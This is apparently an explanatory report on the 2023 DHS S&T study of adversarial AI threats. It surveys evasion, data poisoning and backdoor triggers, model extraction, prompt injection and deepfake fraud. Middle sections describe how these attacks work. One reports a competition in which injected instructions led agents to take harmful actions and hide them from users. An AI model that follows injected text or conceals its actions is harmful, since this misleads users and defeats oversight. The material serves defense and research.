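# The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's 2023 study of adversarial AI threats

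## How the study came about and what is publicly known of it

*Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats: A DHS S&T Study* is a report from the Science and Technology Directorate (S&T), the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It came out around December 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In government use, "adversarial AI" (AAI) can mean an attempt to make an AI system err, leak information or stop working. It can also mean an AI-enabled threat, which is a hostile act, such as fraud or a cyberattack, that uses AI as a tool. This account is based on public descriptions of the study, not its text.

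The most direct description of the study is one sentence on *Partner AI Publications*, a web page listing AI documents from partners of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of DHS that helps protect networks and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the study introduces the concepts of adversarial AI and explores future threats, risks and mitigation strategies, to give the department a "risk-informed approach" to reducing adversarial AI "threats and vulnerabilities". In security planning, "risk-informed" usually means weighing how likely each threat is against how much harm it would do, and putting money and staff where the overall risk is highest.

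That sentence gives the study's sponsor, purpose and broad scope, and shows that its main audience is the department itself. On the same page, CISA lists a policy statement that directs DHS agencies to set rules for buying and using AI, and a framework that offers guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. CISA describes the S&T study in milder terms ("introduces", "explores"), which suggests that it is more a background document for planners than a set of orders.

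The public descriptions do not include the detailed findings, any ranking of the threats or any recommendations. The title mentions mitigation strategies, but CISA's sentence does not show which ones S&T favored, or whether S&T considered attacks on the department's own AI more pressing than threats such as deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass as genuine). CISA also does not define adversarial AI.

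Such a study fit S&T's role. Congress created S&T through the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to research, develop, test and evaluate technology for the department's operating agencies, such as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. DHS calls these agencies components. The directorate's *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* (2021) also makes it an adviser to components that want to buy or build AI. The under secretary who heads S&T is science adviser to the Secretary of Homeland Security, as HSToday notes, and also supports first responders across the country. Its work is varied, and in September 2026, according to Newsroom America, S&T released a market survey of firefighters' helmets and expanded a program against deepfakes and identity fraud. The same month, Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance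 as it ramps up capabilities*, reported that S&T wanted to add testing and evaluation sites.

### Two meanings of "adversarial AI"

An airport baggage scanner might use an image classifier, a program that has learned from many labeled scans to tell a weapon from a hairbrush. An attacker who works out what the program responds to might shape or pack a weapon so that the classifier passes it as harmless, even though a human screener would still find the same image suspicious. Specialists call it evasion when someone changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, gives the example of errant road markings that mislead a driverless car, which may then veer into oncoming traffic.

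Amir Sadovnik, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in Tennessee, explained why this works to reporters at a meeting of the Defense Writers Group (2024). A person designing face recognition by hand might tell the computer to measure the distance between the eyes, but modern systems learn their own features during training, and their builders do not know exactly what those features are. An attacker can therefore alter a face in ways that people would not notice but that make the computer take it for a different person. Sadovnik's colleague Edmon Begoli said that the laboratory had demonstrated the effect, and that Sadovnik had T-shirts with a logo that confuses facial recognition systems.

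The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness* (2021) distinguishes conventional cyberattacks, which exploit human error or something a programmer left out of the code, from adversarial AI attacks, which depend on inherent limitations in the algorithms and their reliance on data. A programmer can usually patch a coding mistake, but can't fix a classifier that has learned the wrong cues by correcting a line of code. Besides evasion, attackers can also corrupt training data or steal the model.

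Voice cloning is an example of the other meaning. A criminal gives a speech generator a recording of a port director's voice, then uses the cloned voice to call the port's accounts office and order an urgent payment. The criminal fools a person without tampering with any AI system. Voice cloning can also be used for election deception, where no money is at stake. Good Morning America reported that a DHS analysis flagged a robocall that seemed to imitate President Joe Biden on the eve of New Hampshire's January 2024 primary.

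The distinction matters because different people have to act. The agency that owns a scanner can test its classifier against deliberate attempts to fool it, control access to the training data and keep a human screener involved. The accounts office may own no AI, and its best protection could be a rule that staff call back on a known number before they pay. Victims of AI-enabled attacks also have no equivalent of the reporting channels for cyberattacks, according to *Leveraging AI To Keep Pace With Nonlinear Change*, an article from AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology.

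Some cases fall under both headings. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that his laboratory had shown how to build malware that an AI-based detector mistakes for harmless software. An intruder using such malware would be attacking an AI system to carry out an ordinary break-in.

Officials have used the term "adversarial AI" inconsistently. The Energy Department reserved it for attacks on AI. Dimitri Kusnezov, then the under secretary in charge of S&T, told an audience in the fall of 2023 that he worried about the "adversarial side of AI", and the examples in MeriTalk's report are hostile uses of AI. Such uses already had another name, "malicious use". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a long forecast of how attackers might use the technology, mentions an even earlier DHS report as one place where the threat had come up. CISA's phrase "threats and vulnerabilities" would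 fit a study of both attacks on AI and hostile uses of it, but that interpretation rests on only three words.

### DHS plans for AI risk before the study

The AI strategy that the Department of Homeland Security (2020) issued on December 3, 2020, three years earlier, already covered both dangers. The third of its five goals was to mitigate AI risks to the department and to the country, including efforts to compromise AI systems and efforts to use AI against the homeland. Under the same goal, the department promised a "comprehensive risk outlook" with corresponding mitigation measures.

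Two of the objectives under that goal bear on the later study. The first commits DHS to a process for continually evaluating AI risks, with expertise from inside the department, from companies and from universities, and for producing a report for the Secretary on current and projected AI risks to the homeland. The second commits DHS to track what its adversaries can do with AI and to counter it. The report described in the first objective, which would cover future risks and draw on outside experts, sounds much like what S&T published in 2023. But no public source says that the study fulfilled that objective, and much of the objective concerns the more routine matter of components continuing to check their own systems for bias and other unintended results.

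S&T followed with its own plan in August 2021, after a working group and a series of workshops with DHS staff the previous autumn. The plan treats the two dangers separately. Attacks on AI systems come under the first goal, research, as part of an effort to make AI trustworthy. According to the plan, an attacker could compromise the training data, exploit gaps in it, or steal, spoof or modify the model. The plan defines adversarial machine learning as the range of techniques for manipulating a model. Confusingly, this passage is headed "Counter Adversarial Uses of Machine Learning", which a newcomer would take to be about the other danger, adversaries' use of AI.

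The 2021 plan covers malicious use of AI under its second goal, which is mostly about helping components adopt tools that already work. S&T says it will advise on the implications and help partners develop "proactive measures and responses", but none of the outcomes listed under that goal concerns malicious use. The plan covers attacks on models in much more depth. S&T had a research program in mind for these, and one result it would count as progress is security mechanisms that make AI systems harder to reverse-engineer.

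In April 2023 Kusnezov, a physicist who had been chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration, told an industry panel that the department needed more awareness of the "adversarial side of AI". According to Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm*, he mentioned deepfakes and ChatGPT's errors, then turned to water and power networks, whose software offers adversaries a new target as the networks become more automated. To illustrate how much data AI might handle at DHS, he said that TSA alone takes five million images a day.

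Kusnezov also said the department had to question "what our risk models are" and whether it was preparing for the right futures. CISA later gave a similar purpose for the study. The head of S&T therefore doubted the existing ways of judging AI risk some months before the study appeared, though he announced no study in the remarks that Defense One reported.

The department's leadership acted the same month. In a memorandum of April 20, 2023, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas ordered the creation of an AI Task Force, and he announced it the next day at the Council on Foreign Relations. Edwards (2023), in *Alejandro Mayorkas Launches New DHS AI Task Force & 90-Day Departmentwide Sprint*, lists its four tasks:

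- use AI to protect the integrity of supply chains and trade;
- use AI against the flow of fentanyl into the country;
- apply AI to digital forensic tools that help find and rescue victims of online child sexual exploitation;
- work with industry, government and universities to assess how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure.

Kusnezov and Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, became co-chairs, with 60 days to produce a concept of operations and a progress report.

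The Task Force was less defensive than news coverage suggested. Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) said it would concentrate on the negative repercussions of AI. But three of its four tasks were to use AI in DHS's own work, and only the one on critical infrastructure could obviously include adversarial AI in either sense. Mayorkas spoke of both leading in the responsible use of AI and "defending against the malicious use of this transformational technology".

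Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the Task Force a positive step. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2023), wrote to Mayorkas on May 15 that she wanted it to succeed but had two concerns, neither of them about adversarial AI. She objected that his memorandum never mentioned border security, and she feared that another initiative would further fragment the federal approach to AI. She asked for a staff briefing within ten days.

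No public source makes the study a product of the Task Force. The visible link is Kusnezov, who ran S&T and co-chaired the group.

### The June 2023 workshop

Two months later, S&T helped organize an event more closely linked to the study. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023) describes the event, a mid-June workshop called "Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial AI Threats". S&T organized it with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, a federally funded research center that the nonprofit MITRE operates for DHS. More than 80 experts from the federal government, the research community, the European Union and Japan met to discuss the opportunities and threats in the evolution of adversarial AI.

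Pacific Northwest, another Energy Department laboratory, sent two data scientists, an adviser and its director of homeland security programs, Ryan Eddy. Eddy said afterwards that generative AI was becoming more accurate and accessible, and that standards and secure systems were needed. His colleague Nell Byler had addressed the other kind of danger the week before, in a presentation on image models at a DHS research summit. Byler's project dealt with a more general form of the baggage scanner's problem, measuring how well models that combine several kinds of image withstand natural and deliberate corruption of those images.

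The workshop's title differs from the study's by one letter and an abbreviation. S&T was behind both, and they came about six months apart. The workshop most likely informed the study, which would fit Eddy's description of the June meetings as a chance to explore how the laboratory's research could inform the department's "future strategy and investments". This is an inference, because the laboratory's August 2023 article does not mention a study and CISA's sentence does not mention a workshop. If it is right, S&T had advice from well outside the department, including from abroad, before it finished writing the study. The public record does not show which of that advice it took.

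S&T and Oak Ridge kept working together after June. Begoli had begun forming a research center on AI security at the start of 2023, and in September, as FORNL (2023) reported, the laboratory formally announced it as the Center for AI Security Research. S&T was one of its federal partners, along with the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate. The center took on analyzing AI's vulnerabilities, threats and risks, from individual privacy to international security. The S&T study came out about three months after the announcement.

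## Attacks on AI systems: what was known in 2023 and what has been learned since

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the known attacks on AI systems for NIST a few weeks after the S&T study came out. The study's own list of threats is not public, but the survey is a good guide to what specialists knew at the time. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published a larger edition in March 2025. Both editions sort attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which may be the inputs to a finished model, its training data, the model itself or the documents it reads. Some attackers control none of these and can only send the model questions.

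### Evasion

In an evasion attack, such as slipping a disguised weapon past a baggage scanner, the attacker controls only the input to a trained model. Researchers showed in 2004 that evasion worked against linear classifiers, the simple models then common in spam filters. Linear classifiers are still the easiest models in which to see why evasion works.

A linear classifier scores an input by multiplying each feature by a weight learned in training and adding the results. The score is w·x, where x is the list of features and w is the list of weights. Suppose a baggage scanner works this way and flags any bag that scores above zero. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε from features with positive weights and adding ε to those with negative weights. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

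In a hypothetical scanner, small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the image has 10,000 features (a grid of 100 by 100 pixels), the mean absolute weight is 0.01, and ε = 0.02. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than 2% of the range. The absolute weights sum to 100, so the score can fall by 2. A bag that scored +1.5 would then score −0.5, and the scanner would pass it. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because most of the small changes would cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, noise would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. Shrinking all the weights would not help the scanner's owner, because the scores of unaltered bags would shrink in proportion.

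Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker can then use those values much as the linear attacker uses the weights. Attackers without that knowledge can probe the model with queries, typically fewer than 1,000 in recent methods, or build a substitute model and hope that what fools the substitute also fools the target. Some attacks use physical objects. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

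According to Vassilev and colleagues, three defenses against deceptive inputs have held up best. Developers can train a model on deceptive examples with the correct labels, which makes it harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They can also classify many noisy copies of an input and take the most common answer, which for some inputs gives a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a certain size. The third defense, formal verification, proves that no small change can alter the result, but it still requires too much computation for large networks. Many other defenses failed soon after publication. One team got past 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 defenses by designing an attack for each.

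### Poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker has to control some of the training data, the model's parameters or the training code. Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse, and its owner will probably notice in routine accuracy tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase. To create one, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the wrong response.

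There are only a few real cases. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them.

Large language models have a different weakness, since their developers gather training text from all over the web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later developers download. A dataset's publisher can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, although according to the 2024 edition this might not scale to some of the largest datasets. Developers can also filter out suspicious examples or inspect a finished model for triggers. These two methods work best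 when there are many poisoned examples or the trigger has a fixed form, but a careful attacker can use few examples and vary the trigger.

Since 2023, researchers have learned more about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the survey, said in NIST's January 2024 announcement that "a few dozen training samples" could be enough. Earlier experiments on language models had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250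 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and a successful attack would make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the team poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

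A bigger dataset therefore does not dilute the poison, as many had hoped it would. The experiment is still quite different from a real attack on a commercial product, because the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves and the main experiments used gibberish, which is easy to measure during training. In a separate test, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

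### Privacy attacks and model extraction

An attacker who can only send queries to a model may still learn things the owner wants to keep secret. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, and a membership inference attack uses that difference to judge whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone is sensitive if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Language models can also reproduce memorized passages, including email addresses and phone numbers. Attackers usually recover more of a text if they already know part of it.

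The best defense for training data is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. The developer chooses a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. A smaller number gives stronger privacy but usually a less accurate model, and developers often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. Under the original definition, a value that high would allow one record to change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 330 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The real protection may be much better, but it is hard to measure.

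Differential privacy does not protect the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker uses the answers to many queries to work out a model's design or parameters, or to build a copy that behaves similarly. Obtaining an exact copy this way is impossible in general, but researchers have recovered some internal details of commercial language models. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for another attack. In the baggage example, an attacker who has learned the weights knows which way to change every pixel. Owners can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

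### Prompt injection

Prompt injection became important only with large language models. The attacker needs to control some text that the model will read. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves them in an email, web page or file that the victim's assistant later reads. Both forms work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Database software had a similar flaw decades ago.

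A prompt injection may cause a chatbot to produce a misleading summary. It could cause an agent, a system in which a language model can use tools such as email or a programmer's terminal, to forward private messages or run malicious code. Developers train models to prioritize their operators' instructions over outside text, mark untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and run separate programs that look for injections. None of these defenses is fully reliable, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what an affected model can do, for example by giving the model that reads outside documents fewer permissions.

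The security company Gray Swan held a three-week public competition with AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes to measure how often such attacks succeed against agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants tried to plant instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and then hide it from the user. In one of the 41 scenarios, they had to get an assistant checking a user's email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge also scored whether the agent's final answer concealed that action.

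The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against models from several developers.

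Dziemian and colleagues call these percentages an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess, so the percentages are not the chance that an ordinary email will hijack an assistant. The study did not test attackers who adapt over several turns, and developers have since released newer models. Still, a rate of 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. Successes also continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants had not run out of ideas.

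### How practical the attacks are

Well before the S&T study, specialists disagreed about whether real adversaries would use such methods. The most skeptical work came from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, in a study for the Defense Department. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI, much as a smuggler might try to hide a weapon from a baggage scanner. It found many of them infeasible outside the laboratory because the attacker would have to know too much about the model and would often have no practical way to deliver the altered input. Older ways of hiding objects were often cheaper and worked better. The study concluded that these attacks posed less risk to the department's systems than the academic literature implied.

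The researchers' main argument was that attackers need too much technical knowledge, but they still recommended that the department estimate what each attack would cost an adversary, find out how much leaked knowledge of a model would help, and combine data from different kinds of sensors so that an attacker would have to fool several at once. The study covered only attacks that hide objects, and it came out in December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT. Its main argument is much weaker for prompt injection, which requires only ordinary language and a place to put it where the system will read it.

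Musser, Lohn and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (April 2023), their report on a July 2022 workshop. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford program on technology and security had invited security specialists from industry, academic researchers, lawyers and government officials. Musser and colleagues agreed that most attacks had so far happened in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting weaknesses in AI, but the workshop participants expected the risk to grow and wanted organizations to start preparing.

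Much of the CSET–Stanford report is about why the usual practice of finding and patching software flaws does not suit AI. A fix may require retraining the whole model, at great expense and with some loss of accuracy. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw, since a person who puts on sunglasses may confuse face recognition without attacking anything. Musser and colleagues expected many organizations to keep vulnerable models in service and try to limit the damage. Most participants endorsed more sharing of information about attacks, and government test beds where developers could have their models' security assessed. They saw no need yet to change the anti-hacking laws.

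The two reports, both of which Andrew Lohn worked on, disagree less than they seem to. RAND assessed how dangerous one kind of attack was at the time, while the workshop considered what to do before the danger grew.

In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories argue that an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. An intruder who can alter the model file doesn't need to calculate how to alter an image. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that could run harmful code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Similar files were still turning up a year later. In late 2022, attackers had uploaded a fake component with the same name as one required by PyTorch, a widely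 used AI toolkit. The fake component stole data from the computers of developers who installed it.

Smith and Ingram's comparison assumes that the attacker already has access to the system, and getting it is often the hardest part of an attack. A traveler with a doctored suitcase doesn't need that access. Still, real cases of evasion also suggest that attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimization. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures of someone else or used deepfakes, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. According to prosecutors, a New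 Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, the S&T partner founded in 2023, studies both the attacks and how realistic they are. Its work covers biometrics, cybersecurity, satellite and map data, and the control of nuclear weapons technology, according to ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. At a meeting the center held for 40 researchers and guests, its staff presented work on face recognition, on influencing language models without access to their inner workings, and on files that combine two file types, which can let them slip into a system. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, described the work as a new field that joins AI research to cybersecurity.

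*Bridging the Gap from Research to Reality* (2026), a chapter from the Oak Ridge laboratory, takes up the problem RAND had raised. Researchers often design an adversarial patch, a printed pattern meant to confuse a vision system, and test it on a single still image, but real objects turn, move and appear in changing light. RAND took the difficulty of real-world attacks as a reason to worry less. The chapter points out that research on defenses has the same weakness, and a defense that works against a flat, motionless patch may not work at a checkpoint. It calls for tests in conditions closer to the physical world.

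### NIST's two editions

The 2025 edition of NIST's survey reflects much of this history. It adds sections on real-world evasion and poisoning, including the fraud cases and the Tay chatbot, and a section on the security of agents, which the 2024 edition covered in a short list item. It also adds a review of benchmarks, a discussion of how to evaluate defenses, and an index that numbers each type of attack. Specialists from the US and British governments' AI institutes joined the original authors.

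The 2024 edition had a category called "abuse", which included using a generative model to produce hate speech or malicious code. The 2025 edition replaced it with "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on a model. The new category is narrower. It bears on the two meanings of adversarial AI because it concerns an attack on the AI system itself, even if the attacker's purpose is to use the system against someone else.

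The new edition also drops the earlier section on model files that run harmful code when someone loads them, the kind of attack Smith and Ingram consider more practical. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI to ordinary cybersecurity. That makes sense for a taxonomy, but an agency that used only this document to plan its defenses would miss some of the easiest attacks.

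The two editions hardly differ on the limits of defenses. In 2024 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that the proposed protections against prompt injection gave no "full immunity", and Apostol Vassilev said in the announcement that anyone who claimed to have solved the theoretical problems was "selling snake oil". The 2025 edition gives more of the reasons. Engineers can prove some encryption methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and theorists have shown that some kinds of protection are impossible without further assumptions. Most defenses are used because they seem to work, and they may fail against the next attack. Making a system more robust can also reduce its accuracy or fairness, so its owner may have to choose which matters more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress,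 still found in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system was immune to misuse.

NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the survey every year, but in early December 2026 it still listed the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues as the final version. Neither edition estimates how likely each attack is or how much risk an organization should accept. An agency taking the kind of "risk-informed approach" that CISA attributes to the S&T study has to make those judgments for each system it runs.

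## Hostile uses of AI: the warnings of 2023 and what followed

The *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023), DHS's yearly report on the threats it expects over the next twelve months, came out in September, about three months before the S&T study. Terrorism remained a top threat, and the department expected illegal drugs made in Mexico to kill more Americans than any other threat. AI was a minor subject, mentioned alongside climate change and natural disasters as something that could make existing dangers worse.

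One of those dangers was disinformation, false or misleading material created or spread to deceive. AI could produce text, images and audio cheaply, and foreign propagandists no longer needed good English. In April 2023 a news site controlled by the Chinese government used a generative AI platform to push a false claim that the United States was running a biological weapons lab in Kazakhstan. In June an account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted a deepfake video disparaging the US president. These examples were modest, since the Kazakhstan story was already in circulation and DHS said Russian operators had used new AI only "in select cases".

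DHS also expected cyberattacks to become faster, larger and harder to detect. Attackers were already testing AI-developed malware that they might use against pipelines and railways, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns*. James McQuiggan of the security firm KnowBe4 told the outlet that AI was a "game changer" for phishing, because attackers could tailor a persuasive message to each target.

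### Kusnezov's examples

A month later, Kusnezov told a technology forum in Washington that the problem went beyond cyberattacks. MeriTalk reported three of his examples, and AI would have a different effect in each.

The first was a flood of false emergency calls. An automated voice could tell a 911 operator that it was hiding from a gunman in an elementary school, then answer the operator's questions in real time. Hoaxers have long made such calls, known as swatting because they aim to send a SWAT team to an address, but each call takes a person who can stay in character. Software could make hundreds at once, and a dispatcher can't ignore a report of a school shooting just because the previous one was false. Kusnezov added that nobody could trace the calls, since they go over the internet.

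In the second example, an immigration officer interviews someone by video and can't tell whether the person is real. Here AI mainly supplies a skill that few people have. Face-swapping software does much of the work of keeping up a convincing disguise through a live conversation.

Kusnezov also mentioned transnational repression, in which a foreign government threatens or harasses its critics abroad. The September assessment covered this at some length without mentioning AI. It described assaults, secret Chinese "police stations" and private investigators whom China and Iran had hired to watch dissidents. All of that takes staff, so AI's most likely effect is to lower the cost. Software can read and translate what hundreds of exiles post and help one operator run many fake accounts. Private surveillance companies have already used hundreds of accounts posing as activists, journalists and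 young women to gather information, according to *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a 2024 brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

CSIS also reported that in late 2024 it cost less than $10 to make half an hour of audio in a chosen person's voice, or to write more than 1,000 individually tailored phishing emails.

### The warnings of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to "save your vote" for November. DHS later analyzed the call and, according to Good Morning America, concluded that the timing of a fake can matter as much as its content, because officials need time to respond before a vote.

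DHS's threat assessment for 2025, released shortly before the November 2024 election, was more measured about cyberattacks than the previous year's. The department expected generative AI to "incrementally enhance" attackers' ability to write malware, scan for weaknesses and deceive people, MeriTalk reported. It also expected terrorist groups to use AI in their messaging and recruitment. Daily Sabah's *US suspects Russia, China, Iran may use AI to influence election* reported the assessment's finding that Russian operators had used AI to build websites that looked like American news outlets. The assessment also covered attacks on AI systems, the other sense of adversarial AI. People had got around chatbots' rules against giving bomb-making instructions, and had tampered with open-source training data.

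In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, DHS released a 99-page report called *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*. Its subject was digital forgeries and how foreign governments and other groups could use them as weapons. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, lists the eight topics on which it offers technical observations:

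- the software behind AI;
- the hardware, together with the competition over AI;
- signs of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work);
- future threats;
- technical intelligence;
- how convenience relates to security;
- the use of several kinds of mitigation at once;
- a response from all parts of the government.

Kusnezov led the study. One of its case studies was a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter on May 22, 2023. RT and the financial site ZeroHedge amplified it, and the stock market briefly fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and took no action. The DHS report urged agencies to "define respective roles" for handling a foreign attack of this kind as it unfolds. Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks* took this to mean that the government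 had no plan, a reasonable reading, though the report was less blunt.

DHS argued for combining several defenses. Edwards mentions training people, automated tools that analyze context, and other ways to stop deepfakes from spreading. In the Pentagon example, a trained editor would hold the picture until someone at the scene confirmed it, and a contextual tool might detect that nobody else nearby had posted a photograph of the smoke. Software that examined only the pixels could miss the fake, or identify it only after traders had sold. GAO reported in 2024 that detectors had limited effectiveness in real-world conditions and that disinformation may keep spreading after someone has exposed it.

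Provenance records are another possible layer. The Department of Defense's January 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*, describes a technical standard for recording where a picture came from and how it was edited. Such a record can help show that a photograph is genuine, but a missing record proves little, since many genuine photographs have none.

### How well people and software spot fakes

CSIS tested whether nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 could tell real media from fakes made with publicly available AI tools. On average they were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as chance. They scored 49% on still images, 54% on audio and 55% on video with sound. They did worse when they didn't know the speaker's language, and older participants had particular trouble with audio. Only 10.7% recognized the most convincing image as AI-made.

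The researchers published these results in March 2024, and generators have improved since. Poorer fakes still contained visible errors, but nobody can count on attackers to use those. The result is less relevant to defenses that don't depend on recognizing a fake by sight or sound, such as calling back on a known number.

In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that someone had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio in unsuccessful attempts to deceive foreign ministers and American politicians through messages. Deceptive media also circulated during that year's war between Iran and Israel. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps journalists check suspected deepfakes, reported in Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that detection was still lagging behind.

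Figures on fraud come mostly from companies that sell protection against it. Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks* reports that Entrust found deepfakes in one in five attempts to defeat biometric checks, and a 58% rise in deepfaked selfies in 2025. Entrust can count only the attempts it notices, and it benefits if the problem looks large. Still, the injection attacks it describes are difficult to defend against. The fraudster feeds a fake video straight into the identity-checking software instead of holding something up to the camera, so there is no mask edge or screen glare to find. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* reported that tests for defenses against injection were still immature.

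### Whether AI only speeds up familiar crimes

Almost everything on DHS's list existed before generative AI, so skeptics can argue that AI mostly makes old crimes faster and that the old defenses remain the right ones. CSIS's brief supports part of this argument. Criminals had quickly taken up AI for financial fraud, where it saves a lot of work, but much less for spreading false stories. A real photograph with a false caption still works well for that and is free to make. DHS's own use of the word "incrementally" also supports the skeptics' view.

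The reply is that small improvements multiply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, each estimates yearly harm as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If AI raised each of the four factors by an illustrative 20%, expected harm would be about 2.07 times as large (1.2⁴), even without any new kind of crime. In seven of the nine models, attackers using the AI available in 2025 posed a greater risk than attackers using little or no AI. No single factor explained the increase, and neither novices nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

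Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these figures for one model, and language models playing the part of experts estimated them for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They estimated much higher risk for AI that could reliably do every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used, so their figures for 2025 AI are probably too low for the stronger models of late 2026.

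In its assessment for 2025, DHS suggested that organizations might automate more of their defenses to cope with a growing number of attacks, which would also ease the strain on their staff, MeriTalk reported.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

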